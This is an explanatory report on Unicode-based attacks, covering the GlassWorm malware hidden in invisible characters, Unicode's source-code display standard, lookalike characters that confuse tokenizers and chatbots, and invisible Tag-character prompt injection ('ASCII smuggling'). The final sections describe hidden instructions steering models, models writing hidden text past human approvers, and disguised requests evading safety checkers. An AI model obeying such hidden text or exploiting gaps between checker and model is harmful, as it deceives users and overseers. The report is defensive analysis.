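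OpenSourceMalware's *GlassWorm Invades GitHub, NPM, VS Code, and Python* connected Aikido's findings with reports that two other security firms, Socket and StepSecurity, released in the same two days. OpenSourceMalware decoded the hidden programs Aikido had discovered and found the same Solana address and some of the same servers as in the other two reports.

| Where | Number affected | How the attackers disguised the code |
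|---|---|---|
| JavaScript and TypeScript repositories on GitHub | at least 151 | Variation selectors |
| Extensions on Open VSX | 72 | Variation selectors in the one that OpenSourceMalware decoded |
| npm packages | at least 10 | Variation selectors |
| Python repositories on GitHub | at least 200 | Ordinary encoding and encryption, all visible |

At least 433 projects were infected. This total doesn't count the people affected, and a repository with many followers may have infected none of them if nobody downloaded it in the days before its owner noticed. The shared address and servers are strong evidence that a single group was responsible. The malware also stopped running on computers with Russian settings, which OpenSourceMalware takes as a sign that the criminals speak Russian.

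The Python repositories show how much the attackers depended on stolen accounts. StepSecurity found that they took the latest legitimate change, added their code and overwrote the project's history, keeping the original author and message. Boucher and Anderson's attacker has to get a change past a reviewer, but GlassWorm's operators could push changes directly without anyone's approval, so for them invisible characters mainly delayed discovery.

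### What the registries changed

Barbero's October 2025 post promised access tokens that expire sooner, faster revocation, and automatic scans of extensions at the time of publication. The scans took longer to introduce. According to the Eclipse Foundation's *Strengthening supply-chain security in Open VSX*, the registry had until then relied mainly on investigating reported extensions. To reduce false positives, the Foundation planned to monitor new uploads without blocking any in February 2026, then start enforcement in March. The new checks look for impersonated names, leaked credentials and known malicious patterns, and can hold a suspicious extension for human review.

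Malicious extensions continued to appear. In August 2026, *Fake Open VSX Extensions Harvest Private Repo and CI Data* (Mascellino, 2026) reported 77 counterfeit extensions on Open VSX that all contacted one domain; 19 of them collected details of developers' code projects and build systems. In October, *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders* (Boychenko, 2026) described two malicious colour themes linked to GlassWorm that had thousands of installs across Open VSX and Microsoft's marketplace. These cases show that malicious extensions can get past the checks, but judging the checks fairly would also require knowing how many uploads they blocked.

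### Lists that stop at the last incident

Several of these defences were lists of forbidden characters, and each list covered only the characters its makers had in mind. Solidity's compiler rejected some bidirectional controls and let others through. GitHub's 2021 banner covered all of them but left out lookalike letters, which already had their own CVE number. The extended banner of 2025 was supposed to cover hidden text, but no warning appeared on GlassWorm's variation selectors. The lists were still useful. Boucher and Anderson's search suggests that a warning about unclosed controls produces almost no false alarms, and removing it because attackers have switched to other methods would let them use unclosed controls again.

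The same gap can exist in a language's standard library, which programmers often use to check whether a character is printable instead of keeping their own list. Go's library classed variation selectors as printable although they are invisible, and in December 2025 a contributor proposed excluding them (Go's *unicode*, 2025). Any program that relied on this check to find hidden text would have missed GlassWorm's.

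A rule based on context can avoid the false alarms that a blanket ban on variation selectors would cause. *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* (Freytag, Davis and Scherer, 2026) proposed such a rule for the Unicode standard in March. A variation selector would be legitimate only directly after a character that can take one. Software should display a misplaced selector with the symbol for a missing glyph, usually an empty box. The same would apply to Tag characters outside a valid flag emoji and to most cases in which an invisible character directly follows a copy of itself. An emoji with one selector would look normal, while the string that Endor Labs examined would appear as thousands of boxes.

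The proposal was a response to outside organisations that wanted to use variation selectors to attach invisible metadata to plain text, not to GlassWorm. Unicode Consortium minutes record a long discussion of the security problems and a decision to set up a formal link with the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops labels for the origin of digital media. Freytag and his colleagues nevertheless list spoofing and prompt injection among the attacks that misplaced characters make possible. If the metadata schemes had gone ahead, long runs of variation selectors would have become normal in honest text and stopped being a useful warning sign. The Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0* announced clearer wording on variation sequences, but the rule only helps once editors, terminals and code hosts implement it.

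The opposite approach is to list what a file may contain and flag everything else, as curl does. Like Unicode's General Security Profile for Identifiers, this catches characters that no attacker has used yet. It suits a project whose files are nearly all English and ASCII. In a project with Persian documentation or Hebrew test data, exceptions would soon make up much of the list.

No rule about characters would have stopped the whole March campaign, because roughly 200 of the 433 infected projects were Python repositories whose malicious code contained only visible characters. The attackers had made this code unreadable with ordinary encoding, so finding it meant looking for suspicious behaviour, such as a program that decodes a long string and runs the result.

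## Unicode's standard for displaying source code

Most of the emergency fixes for Trojan Source searched files for particular characters. The Unicode Consortium's Technical Standard 55 instead addresses reordered code by having editors arrange each line according to the programming language's grammar, so reviewers see the parts in the order the compiler reads them. The standard assigns the problems that better display cannot solve to language designers and toolmakers.

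### From a proposal to a standard

The project grew out of exchanges on Twitter in November 2021, as Robin Leroy recalled in *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2023), the outline of a conference talk. Leroy became one of the standard's two editors, along with Mark Davis, a co-founder of the Unicode Consortium who had drafted Technical Report 36 in 2004.

In January 2022, Davis, Leroy and colleagues proposed a temporary working group in *Avoiding Source Code Spoofing*. They pointed out that the control characters behind the Trojan Source attack dated from the first version of Unicode in 1991, and that the Unicode Consortium had documented their effects for years. A few developers had followed the Consortium's advice. Rust's compiler warned about confusable names, and Microsoft's Visual Studio already kept the parts of a line in order. Such cases were rare, though, and the proposers concluded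 that the Consortium could not expect compiler developers to find the advice in documents written for text specialists.

The group started in February 2022, brought in outside experts on compilers and editors, and had a full draft by October. Public review ran until 4 July 2023, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Draft UTS #55, Unicode Source Code Handling* (2023). On 13 September, Davis's *Source Code Handling* (2023) announced the finished standard and the group's retirement. Version 2, dated 29 January 2024, corrected the advice on comparing names in languages that ignore capitalization. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Recent Releases* (2026) still listed it as current in April.

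### A misleading loop with no control characters

In Unicode's standard, *Unicode Source Code Handling*, Leroy and Davis (2024) write that "the solution is not to forbid the directional formatting characters". Their best evidence is a line of Ada code that misleads the reader without containing any of these characters.

The line appears to start a loop over the Hebrew alphabet, from the first letter, alef, to the last, tav. If A stands for alef and T for tav, the file contains the range 'T' .. 'A', but the screen shows 'A' .. 'T'. The quotation marks, spaces and dots between the letters are neutral characters with Hebrew on both sides, so the bidirectional algorithm gives them the Hebrew direction and displays the whole stretch from right to left. Ada treats a range that starts above its end as empty, so the loop never runs.

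Boucher and Anderson's rule against unclosed controls would not flag this line, and neither would any other search for control characters. The reversal also misleads honest programmers, who may write the range correctly, see it backwards on the screen and "repair" it into a loop that does nothing.

In their 2022 proposal, Davis and colleagues considered letting linters require programmers to replace bidirectional controls in source code with visible codes. This would have solved much of the reordering problem, but they admitted that people who write comments in right-to-left languages might have to reword and split those comments. The finished standard drops the idea of a ban and recommends a warning only when a control affects text outside the comment or string that contains it.

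### How an editor should order a line

Leroy and Davis divide a line of code into atoms. An atom is a piece whose place in the sequence is part of the language's grammar, so an editor must never split it on screen. Each name, keyword, number and run of spaces is an atom. A string has three atoms: the opening quotation mark, the contents and the closing quotation mark. This division keeps Hebrew contents from moving a quotation mark out of place.

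One of the standard's examples is a line of Rust containing a variable with a two-letter Hebrew name, written here as TV. The line has thirteen atoms, six of which are spaces.

| Version of the line | Order of the characters |
|---|---|
| Stored in the file | if x + TV == 1 { |
| Displayed as ordinary text | if x + 1 == VT { |
| Displayed by atoms | if x + VT == 1 { |

A Hebrew reader reads VT from the right, as TV. In the ordinary display, the algorithm treats the Hebrew name and the equals signs and digit after it as one right-to-left stretch, and reverses the whole stretch. The reviewer sees a test of whether x plus one equals the variable, but the compiler tests whether x plus the variable equals one, and both are valid Rust.

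An editor that follows the standard places the atoms from left to right in their stored order and applies the bidirectional algorithm separately inside each one. The Hebrew letters still run from right to left, but they do not affect the order of the other atoms. The same method would display the Ada range as 'T' .. 'A', so the reviewer could see the mistake.

Forcing every character into left-to-right order would be simpler, but it would garble words in right-to-left scripts. Leroy and Davis give an Arabic string that would then look like "welcome" with badly joined letters, although the program prints "forbidden father". As an exception, each line of a comment takes its direction from its first strongly directional character, so a line that starts in Hebrew is displayed from right to left.

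Strings that contain a small language of their own are harder to display correctly. One example is a regular expression, a search pattern that mixes literal text with symbols. When a pattern for the Hebrew equivalent of "Google, Inc." is displayed as ordinary text, it seems to match "Inc. ,Google". Treating each symbol as an atom produces a different wrong reading. The editor has to parse the pattern and keep its symbols from affecting the order of the words around them. Most code on web pages is easier to handle, because a page that colours code already wraps its pieces in separate HTML elements, and the developer only has to set a direction on each.

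The standard also recommends an option to reveal invisible characters without cancelling their effects. Leroy and Davis say that Visual Studio Code marks variation selectors as they suggest, with an outline around the character that the selector follows. Yet the same editor displayed none of the thousands of selectors in GlassWorm's string. Part of the reason may be that an outline suits a stray selector in a variable name much better than a hidden program. Selectors in an unbroken row all attach to the same preceding character, so even a working outline would appear only once, around the mark that opens the string.

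### What languages should settle

A programming language needs a rule for when two names are the same. The é in a variable name can be stored in either of two canonically equivalent forms, and other software may later convert one into the other. Leroy and Davis recommend that compilers treat both forms as the same name, using NFC normalization for case-sensitive languages and NFKC for case-insensitive ones.

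They exempt the contents of strings, which a compiler should never normalize silently because strings are the program's data. A developer testing a search engine, for instance, may need both spellings of é in the same file.

If an existing language starts normalizing identifiers, some programs can break without an error message. The standard includes a French C++ program that counts printed lines with two variables. Both names look like *lignes_imprimées*, but they use different forms of é. The program works if the compiler treats the names as different. If the compiler normalized them, the program would report twice the true number of lines for each document and a total of zero. Compilers should therefore warn about such pairs of names before the language changes.

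Compilers and editors must also treat the same characters as line endings. Unicode has several rare line-ending characters that editors display as line breaks but some compilers ignore. In a C example, one of these characters follows a comment, and a safety check appears on the next line of the screen. The C compiler does not recognize the line break, so it treats the check as part of the comment and leaves it out of the program. Leroy and Davis recommend that languages either recognize the same line endings as editors or reject those they do not recognize, even in comments.

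### Warnings about names

A better display cannot distinguish a Latin i from a Cyrillic і, so the standard leaves it to compilers and linters to detect lookalike names. These tools use Unicode's confusables data to compute a skeleton for each name, in which lookalike characters become the same, and warn when two different names have the same skeleton. The standard includes a C function that seems to fill a whole table with zeros but fills only the diagonal, because the inner loop counts with a Cyrillic і.

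The two names may be in different files, so how well the check works depends on how much of the program the tool has access to. An editor might compare the names in one file or in a whole project. A compiler can limit the comparison to names that are visible at the same point in the program, which avoids false alarms about unrelated variables.

Leroy and Davis advise against marking every character that resembles an ASCII one. Programmers who write Russian or Greek in their code would see so many false alarms that they would turn the marking off, yet they are the people most likely to mix letters by accident. For example, a Russian programmer naming something "HTTP" plus the Russian word for "response" may switch keyboards one letter too late and type a Latin O at the start of the Russian word. The code then fails to compile, and the programmer can't see why because the Latin and Cyrillic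 letters look the same.

The mixed-script check that browsers use would also reject legitimate names that mix alphabets, such as Δt. Unicode's standard splits a name into chunks at underscores and changes of capitalization, and checks each chunk separately. A Russian chunk that ends in a Latin a gets a warning, since an all-Cyrillic version looks the same. Δt gets no warning, because neither letter has a lookalike in the other's alphabet.

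### Code for places that display plain text

Terminals, emailed patches and error messages display code as plain text, so the standard defines a conversion for them that changes the file itself. A tool doing this conversion removes any directional marks between atoms, then inserts a left-to-right mark after each atom that could make its neighbours display in right-to-left order. In the Rust line, it adds one invisible mark after TV, and the line appears correctly in an ordinary terminal.

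The conversion also undoes deliberate tricks. Another Rust line in the standard appears to shift a number's bits right but actually shifts them left, because invisible marks make the operator display backwards. The conversion strips those marks. It closes unclosed controls in comments that end mid-line and reports an error for those in strings, so it would deal with Trojan Source's main effects. Converting a file twice gives the same result as converting it once, so a project can require every file to be converted.

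The conversion inserts directional marks between atoms, so it works only if the language ignores them there. Ada 2012 and Rust both accept them. The conversion does not handle regular expressions or other languages inside strings, and certain unpaired brackets in strings can still appear in the wrong order. A project that scans for invisible characters also has to exempt the inserted marks, or the scan will flag them.

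### Why the compiler should mostly stay out of it

Leroy and Davis argue that these problems affect only code that a person looks at. Programs generate a great deal of code that goes straight to a compiler, which in their view should not need "complex legality rules inspired by visual spoofing concerns". Language definitions also change more slowly than Unicode. Leroy (2025), in *Adjust identifier following new Unicode recommendations*, adds that any solution to spoofing is bound to be unstable, and so a poor basis for deciding which names are valid. A compiler may still issue warnings that a project can turn off.

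Python's security team had reached a similar view on the day of the Trojan Source disclosure. The team wanted code editors, diff viewers and repository websites to handle the attack, according to the *pre-PEP*, a message to Python's developers.

Like Boucher and Anderson, the Unicode Consortium would flag a bidirectional control whose effect extends beyond a comment or string, but they disagree about whether the program should still compile. The Consortium's approach avoids problems for people who generate code, but it leaves the decision to each project, though some projects never decide.

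### How far developers have adopted it

The standard names several products that follow parts of its advice, as of January 2024.

| Product | Advice it follows | Where it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Visual Studio, and Visual Studio Code since version 1.66 | Displays code by atoms | Comments always run left to right |
| Notepad | Uses the suggested symbols for joiners and directional marks | None mentioned |
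| Rust | Warns about confusable names and uncommon characters | Misses names that look alike only after reordering, and ends lines only at a line feed |
| Ada 2012 | Recognizes the recommended line endings and ignores invisible formatting characters between words | None mentioned |

This is weak evidence of the standard's influence, because most of these features are older than the standard. Visual Studio Code is the closest to a direct result. In April 2022, *Status report of the source code working group for UTC #171* (Leroy and Davis, 2022) noted that the editor had recently adopted the display principles the working group was then writing down. The list includes no code hosts or review websites, where reviewers do much of their reading.

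*Add a code safety checker for some trojan source code attacks* (2022) describes a banner that Review Board, a code review tool, shows above any change containing zero-width spaces or bidirectional text. Two days later, Review Board's developers added a search for lookalikes of ordinary Latin characters, but limited it because so many non-Latin characters are legitimate. This approach is close to the character-by-character marking that Leroy and Davis later advised against.

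The C++ committee has followed Unicode's advice selectively. It accepted Leroy's proposal to allow mathematical symbols such as ∇ and superscripts in names, and a GCC developer posted a patch to implement it in June 2026, according to Polacek (2026), in *[C++29] P3658R1, Adjust identifier following new Unicode recommendations*. The change makes C++ more permissive and answers complaints from programmers whose code had stopped compiling after an earlier restriction.

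The advice on line endings has been less successful. In 2025 the committee removed a rule that had restricted two of the rare characters in single-line comments. SG16 (2025), the committee's study group on text, recorded that the language designers were reluctant to follow the Unicode recommendation. Some compiler makers objected because their compilers skip comments quickly by processing many characters at once, and they feared that having to report particular characters would prevent this. SG16 also listed the option of treating the matter as a "presentation issue" that needs no change to the language.

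That is Leroy and Davis's own argument about reordering, used against another part of their standard. It fits line endings less well, because an editor that follows Unicode's general rules will start a new line at these characters whatever the compiler does. *Diagnose vertical white space in single line comments*, cor3ntin's request to the developers of the Clang compiler, proposes a warning as a compromise.

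## Lookalike characters in the input of language models

The Unicode Consortium advises compilers to normalize the names in a program but never the contents of its strings, because strings are data. Almost everything a language model reads is also data, such as emails, web pages, price lists and homework questions. The older remedy of folding variant characters into one standard form is therefore riskier for a model's input than for a list of usernames.

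### What tokenizers do before they split text

Developers of open models often build their tokenizers with a library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models. Normalization is optional in the library, according to Hugging Face's *Components*. The company's *Normalizers* lists the standard forms NFD and NFKC among the choices.

Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, recorded what the developers of 14 published tokenizers had chosen.

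| Normalization before splitting | Tokenizers |
|---|---|
| None | GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Gemma 2, Phi-3, Tekken, GPT-2, BLOOM, Comma, mBERT, ByT5 |
| NFC | Qwen 3, Aya |
| NFD | TokenMonster |
| NFKC | XGLM |

Most of these developers leave the text as it is, partly because a model can only write what its tokenizer can represent. XGLM, a multilingual model from Meta, cannot reproduce a superscript or a circled letter, because its tokenizer turns both into plain characters. But when developers leave the text alone, the vocabulary may contain two tokens for é that look the same, one for each way of storing the letter.

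Several of these tokenizers belong to models that their makers have since replaced, but developers often reuse tokenizers in later models. Meta, for example, used GPT-2's tokenizer for its OPT models. A decision about normalization can therefore affect models whose developers never considered it.

### One sentence, two normalization forms

Suppose a web page contains the sentence "Ｐａｙ 2⁵ euros to pаypal". The first word is in full-width letters, which let Latin text line up with Chinese and Japanese characters. The amount is two to the fifth power, or 32. The second letter of the last word is a Cyrillic а.

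| Stage | First word | Amount | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stored | Ｐａｙ | 2⁵ | pаypal, with Cyrillic а |
| After NFC | Ｐａｙ | 2⁵ | pаypal, with Cyrillic а |
| After NFKC | Pay | 25 | pаypal, with Cyrillic а |

The GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 tokenizers split the stored version of the sentence into tokens. Qwen 3's tokenizer first applies NFC, which leaves the sentence unchanged because it has no accented letters. XGLM's tokenizer applies NFKC and so splits the third version, in which the first word is correct but the payment is seven euros lower and the false name remains.

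The change to the amount is the worst of these effects because nothing in the model's input reveals it. A footnote mark causes the same kind of error, since a price of 40 followed by a raised 1 becomes 401. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that the transformation is irreversible. A model that receives "25" cannot tell whether the page had 2⁵ or 25.

### Why folding every lookalike damages text

A developer could add a table that replaces each Cyrillic or Greek lookalike with its Latin counterpart. This would correct the payee's name in the example, but a table that ignores context would also change legitimate text. The Russian word сор ("litter") consists entirely of letters with Latin lookalikes, so it would become the English word "cop". Most other Russian words, and many Greek ones, would become a mix of alphabets, as they do in a skeleton.

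Folding would also damage mathematical text. Physicists write the pressure at depth h in water as p = ρgh, where the Greek letter rho is the density. If a table folds rho into p, the formula becomes the meaningless p = pgh.

Folding does less harm when a program only classifies text, because its readers keep the original. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a detector of AI-generated text that cleans its input in five steps:

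1. It replaces lookalikes, using a selected table of Cyrillic, Greek, full-width and stylised Latin characters.
2. It converts curly quotation marks, dashes and fractions to ASCII.
3. It splits characters into their parts, deletes the accents and other combining marks, and recombines the rest with NFC.
4. It deletes every invisible formatting character.
5. It collapses repeated spaces.

Some of these steps would be unacceptable for input to a general assistant, because deleting combining marks removes the accents from French and deleting formatting characters removes the zero-width non-joiners that Persian needs.

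The detector's developers originally cleaned both the training text and the text to be classified. They found that cleaning the training text removed the disguised examples the detector could learn from, so the final version trains on raw text and cleans only the text to be classified, where cleaning was an effective defence.

### "Bad Characters" in 2021

Research on how language software handles disguised characters predates today's chatbots. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) tested five open-source and three commercial systems covering five tasks: translation, detecting toxic comments, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, finding names in text, and recognizing emotions.

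The researchers altered sentences in ways a reader would not notice, using homoglyphs, invisible characters, bidirectional controls, and deletion characters such as the backspace. A search program tried different placements for up to ten rounds and kept the ones that did the most damage. It could make at most five changes to a sentence and had access only to each system's output.

One change to the text significantly reduced performance, and three were enough to break most of the models. Homoglyphs, reordering and deletions each reduced the performance of IBM's toxic-comment classifier by up to 75%. Attacks aimed at a particular wrong answer succeeded up to 80% of the time in the sentence-comparison task and up to 90% in the name-finding task. In Google Translate, a single Cyrillic а turned "paypal" into папа, Russian for "father".

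These are worst cases that a search found, so they don't estimate how much an occasional stray character would matter. The commercial tests were also small, with 20 sentences for each translation service and 50 for Google's toxicity detector. Part of the weakness arose because several systems of the time replaced any token outside their dictionary with a single "unknown" placeholder, losing whatever the character had contributed. A byte-level tokenizer always passes on the bytes, which a model can learn to interpret.

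Invisible characters had no effect on three of the systems. Boucher and colleagues thought this was probably because the tokenizers discarded the characters or because the training data included them.

They also tested a defence against all four kinds of change, which draws the text as an image and reads it back with OCR. On 500 altered sentences, this stopped every attack that used invisible, reordering or deletion characters, and most of those that used homoglyphs. It also reduced translation quality on ordinary sentences by 6.2%, because the OCR program sometimes misread them. The test favoured the defence, because the researchers had tuned the OCR program to the one font they used for drawing.

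Boucher and colleagues thought homoglyphs were perhaps the hardest of the four kinds of attack to defend against. They wrote that a good table of replacements would work about as well as OCR, but that making one would be "a daunting task" because Unicode is so large.

### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers

Comparing commercial models cannot isolate the effect of a tokenizer, because the models also differ in size and training data. Altıntaş and colleagues therefore trained 14 models with the same design, starting values and mixture of training text, but each with a different published tokenizer. Each model has about a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), not counting those tied to its vocabulary.

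The researchers tested the models on easy multiple-choice completions such as "The capital of France is". They then altered the questions and measured the relative drop in accuracy. A model that answers 90% of the original questions correctly and 45% of the altered ones has a relative drop of 50%.

| Tokenizer | Normalization | Drop with homoglyphs | Drop with full-width letters |
|---|---|---|---|
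| XGLM | NFKC | 3% | 7% |
| Phi-3 | None | 3% | 54% |
| Qwen 3 | NFC | 11% | 67% |
| Llama 3.2 | None | 12% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | None | 14% | 62% |
| Aya | NFC | 28% | 68% |
| Average of all 14 | | 11% | 57% |

NFKC accounts for the result with full-width letters but not for the homoglyph column, where Phi-3's tokenizer, which does no normalization, does as well as XGLM's. Small differences in that column may mean little, because the English part of the benchmark has 1,180 items across 42 kinds of alteration, or about 28 for each. The gap between Phi-3 and GPT-4o could come down to three questions.

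Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokenizer matters more for robustness than model size. They trained models with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer at 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters. Unicode styling reduced accuracy by 57% to 60% at all three sizes, although the largest model answered many more of the original questions correctly.

Their tests of models from other developers fit this conclusion less well. Within the Qwen 3 family, the drop on styled text was about 50% for the two smallest models tested and between 30% and 38% for the four larger ones. More extensive training seems to teach a model to read some of the text its tokenizer doesn't repair. All the models were small by the standards of late 2026, and most had not been trained to follow instructions.

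### How ChatGPT and Gemini cope

University teachers tested lookalike characters on widely used chatbots in *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (Alexander, Juneja and colleagues, 2026). They tried to write homework questions that students could read normally but chatbots would answer wrongly. They assumed that students would paste the questions into the chatbot rather than retype them.

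Replacing letters alone mostly failed to stop the models from answering. ChatGPT and Gemini could answer a standard question about irrational numbers even after the researchers had altered nearly every character and made it hard for people to read. According to the researchers, the models can reconstruct the wording because homework questions often come from textbooks they have seen many times. When the researchers deleted "rational" from "a nonzero rational number", the models still answered about a nonzero rational number, as in the textbook.

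The models made these errors by solving the familiar version of a problem instead of the one in the prompt. In one test, the eight-gallon jug in a classic puzzle was changed to six gallons, with the 6 written as a lookalike character that any person would recognize. Gemini started its solution with an eight-gallon jug. In another case, ChatGPT remarked that a couple of symbols had not displayed correctly, then solved the textbook problem instead of asking what they were.

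The main experiment used 69 text-only questions from a set of 164. Alexander and colleagues report fooling the models on every question, after an average of 1.54 attempts for ChatGPT and 1.67 for Gemini. They replaced about three characters per attempt. They tried Claude on only a few questions because it required an account, and they feared that a saved history of their prompts might make the method less effective.

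The experiment shows that such errors are possible and easy to find, but it does not measure how often lookalikes cause them. The researchers kept trying versions until one worked. They do not report how many of the rewritten questions the models got right in ordinary characters, so some failures may come from the rewriting. The smallest number of replaced characters was zero, which suggests at least one failure involved no lookalike.

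For other uses of AI, the risk is that a model will misread a disguised number as a more likely one. A lookalike character in a familiar sentence does little damage because the surrounding words make the meaning clear, but the context in an invoice or a dosage table may not show what a digit should be.

### Disguised Chinese text and content moderation

*SinoGlyphBench* (2026) provides the clean comparison that the homework study lacks. It tests 12 language models as moderators of Chinese text, scoring each model on both the original texts and matched versions with disguised characters. Average accuracy was 6.1 percentage points lower on the disguised versions. This drop stayed between 5.6 and 6.9 points when any one model was left out, so it doesn't depend on a single weak model.

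The disguises made the models miss more harmful texts and wrongly classify more harmless texts as harmful. A stricter threshold would therefore not be enough, because it would reduce the misses but add to the false alarms.

A drop of 6.1 points is much smaller than the near-total failures of 2021, but the results aren't directly comparable because the older study searched for the most damaging version of each sentence and tested different systems and languages. A six-point drop would still mean many wrong decisions for a moderation service that handles millions of messages.

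### When the checker and the model read different text

Many AI systems have a separate checker, such as a list of forbidden words, a small classifier or another language model, that examines text before the main model receives it. If the two components clean the text differently, the main model may act on text that the checker never examined.

Suppose the input contains "Ｐａｙ 2⁵ euros", and the checker applies NFKC but the main model does not. The checker approves a payment of 25 euros, and the main model makes one of 32. If only the main model's input is normalized, the checker searches the raw text for "Pay" and finds nothing, because the word is in full-width letters, while the main model receives the plain word.

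The mismatch also affects harmless text. Altıntaş and colleagues found that the tokenizer of mBERT, an older multilingual model from Google, replaces the Turkish word *ineğin* ("the cow's") with its marker for an unknown word. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the word into three pieces without losing any of it. A checker built on mBERT could not identify a word that the main model can read in full. The mBERT tokenizer also normalizes or removes zero-width characters, which GPT-4o's tokenizer keeps.

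Even if the checker and the main model normalize text in the same way, the main model may be better at working out what a disguised text means. In *Unvalidated Trust*, Schwarz (2025) tested three commercial models and a small local one in August and September 2025. In several settings, configurations that were better at reconstructing a disguised request were also more likely to fulfill it, unless a safeguard intervened at that stage. Schwarz also found counterexamples. The results suggest that the ability ChatGPT uses to repair a homework question could also let a model follow a request that a weaker checker failed to recognize.

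A checker can also pass text that changes afterwards. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025), a paper about byte-level tokenizers, quotes the Unicode standard's warning against silently dropping invalid byte sequences. When a program deletes something from the middle of a text, the parts on either side join up and can take on a new meaning, so two harmless-looking fragments can form a forbidden word after the check. The pipeline therefore has to clean text before checking it and give the model exactly the version that passed.

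### Comparing, logging and testing

A developer can look for this mismatch by comparing the raw text with the normalized text. In the payment example, the comparison would flag the first word and the amount, which a person or a stricter check could then review. It would not flag the name, so names also need a mixed-script check or a skeleton comparison.

Harmless text can also differ between the two versions. Japanese writers often use full-width letters and digits, and NFKC changes these as well as the "²" in "m²". The comparison is therefore more useful for choosing which passages to review than for rejecting documents.

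A developer should also log each character that a program drops or replaces. Otherwise, nobody can later discover that the model's "25" was originally 2⁵. Hugging Face's library makes this fairly easy because it tracks how the normalized text lines up with the original, so a program can trace each token back to its original characters. A developer who writes a separate cleaning step has to record these links too.

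Developers can also test whether the checker's tokenizer and the main model's tokenizer handle Unicode the same way. They can run a fixed set of strings through both, including accented letters, superscripts, full-width text and several alphabets, and compare the results. mBERT paired with GPT-4o would fail this test on the Turkish word. The test needs repeating after every update, because a new tokenizer or a new version of the Unicode data can change the results.

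*UTF-8 Plumbing* also covers a gap that this test leaves if users can supply their own tokens. Geh and colleagues found that models gave radically different answers to the same prompt when it was split into tokens differently, and some of the answers broke the models' safety restrictions. A provider can prevent this by accepting only well-formed UTF-8 text and doing all the tokenizing itself.

Schwarz proposes broader controls. Developers should treat any decoded or transformed text as untrusted until it is reclassified, label each part of the model's input with its origin and permissions, and add checks where the model plans, calls tools or writes to memory. Countermind, Schwarz's design for implementing these controls, had not yet been evaluated empirically.

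Even if the checker and the main model received identical input, they might interpret it differently. ChatGPT read the same lookalike of the digit 7 as the symbol π in one version of a question and as a 1 in another. To find such disagreements, a developer would have to compare the two models' interpretations as well as their input, for example by having both output the amount and the payee before any payment goes out.

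## Invisible Tag characters that language models can read

Tag characters are copies of ASCII characters that, unlike a full-width letter or a Cyrillic а, are invisible on the screen. Spammers used them to break up the word "funding", but a run of them can also spell a whole sentence that no reader sees. Researchers have known since January 2024 that some language models can read such sentences and follow them as instructions.

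### A language label that was costly on purpose

In the late 1990s, the designers of some internet protocols, including ACAP, which stored users' settings on a server, wanted plain text to indicate its language. One proposal would have encoded the language in byte sequences that UTF-8 leaves unused, which engineers soon judged a very bad idea (Dürst, 2014, *For v3*). The Unicode Consortium offered the Tag characters as a compromise. *Language Tagging in Unicode Plain Text* (Whistler and Adams, 1999) described them as a set that software could strictly separate from ordinary text.

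Dürst, who later helped to retire the scheme, wrote that the Consortium deliberately put the characters in a remote part of the code space, where each one takes four bytes. A full language label could easily take 20 bytes or more, which he called "a clear hint" that nobody really recommended them. He knew of no protocol except ACAP that adopted them. In *Deprecating Unicode Language Tag Characters*, Whistler, Adams and colleagues (2010) called the scheme "an idea whose time never quite came" and reclassified it as historic. They expected any effect on internet security to be positive.

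Deprecating the Tag characters changed little in practice, because the Unicode Consortium never removes a character. Their later reuse in flag emoji did make a difference, because until then a program could have deleted all of them with almost no harm. Ewell (2017), in *Unicode Emoji 5.0 characters now final*, quotes the March 2017 announcement of the flags for England, Scotland and Wales. According to the Consortium's *Chapter 23*, the only Tag character still deprecated is U+E0001, which opened a language label.

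According to the Unicode Consortium's emoji standard, software that doesn't recognize Tag characters will show them as invisible, with no effect on the characters around them. This is sensible for a label if programs either understand the label or skip it. A language model does neither, and how it interprets the characters depends on its training.

### Goodside's demonstration

On 11 January 2024 the researcher Riley Goodside posted on Twitter that he had pasted harmless-looking text into ChatGPT, and an invisible instruction in it had made ChatGPT draw a picture with DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. According to Cisco, a Twitter user soon pointed out that xAI's chatbot Grok was affected too.

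A few days later Johann Rehberger published a tool that reveals such text. *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, a post on his security blog Embrace The Red, also describes the reverse case, in which a model writes Tag characters into its answer. The user sees a normal reply and may copy or forward it with the hidden text. Rehberger saw a particular danger for systems that rely on a person to approve an agent's actions, since that person could not see all the text they were approving.

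The method became known as ASCII smuggling. Unlike GlassWorm's hidden code, the text needs no visible decoding routine. In Goodside's example, the model decoded it.

### Why a model can read them

Several explanations are in circulation, and only the last two in this table rest on an experiment.

| Explanation | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The tokenizer breaks each Tag character into a part common to all of them and a part that identifies the letter | Rich Harang, whose account Cisco reports | Conjecture |
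| The training data contained Tag characters | Rehberger | Conjecture |
| Companies' tokenizers or training data treat different invisible characters differently | Graves | Conjecture |
| The model writes a program that decodes the text | Graves | Tested |
| Somebody has told the model how the encoding works | Graves | Tested |

Harang's explanation fits how UTF-8 works. Every Tag character starts with the same two bytes, and the other two follow the order of ASCII. If a tokenizer has no single token for the character, it passes on these bytes in pieces, and a model could learn to ignore the constant pieces. Cisco's claim that the tokenizer recovers the "original characters" goes too far, because a Tag character contains no ordinary letter. The model still has to learn which Tag letter matches which ASCII letter, so a full explanation also needs something like Rehberger's.

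Tests of older models suggest that the success of hidden Tag instructions depends on more than the tokenizer. In January 2025 Trend Micro, a security company, used a standard set of Tag-text prompts on seven models hosted by Amazon. The hidden instruction succeeded 87.5% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 56% with a later version of the same model. The three Claude 3 models ranged from 12.5% to 31%, and two models from the French company Mistral were at 6% and 3%. Such large differences within one company's models would be surprising if only the tokenizer mattered. All seven rates are multiples of 1/32, so each may be based on as few as 32 attempts, and the two Mistral models may differ by a single success.

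A success rate also doesn't distinguish models that can't read hidden text from models that read it and decline to act on it. Telling them apart requires a test that varies how much help each model gets.

### Reverse CAPTCHA

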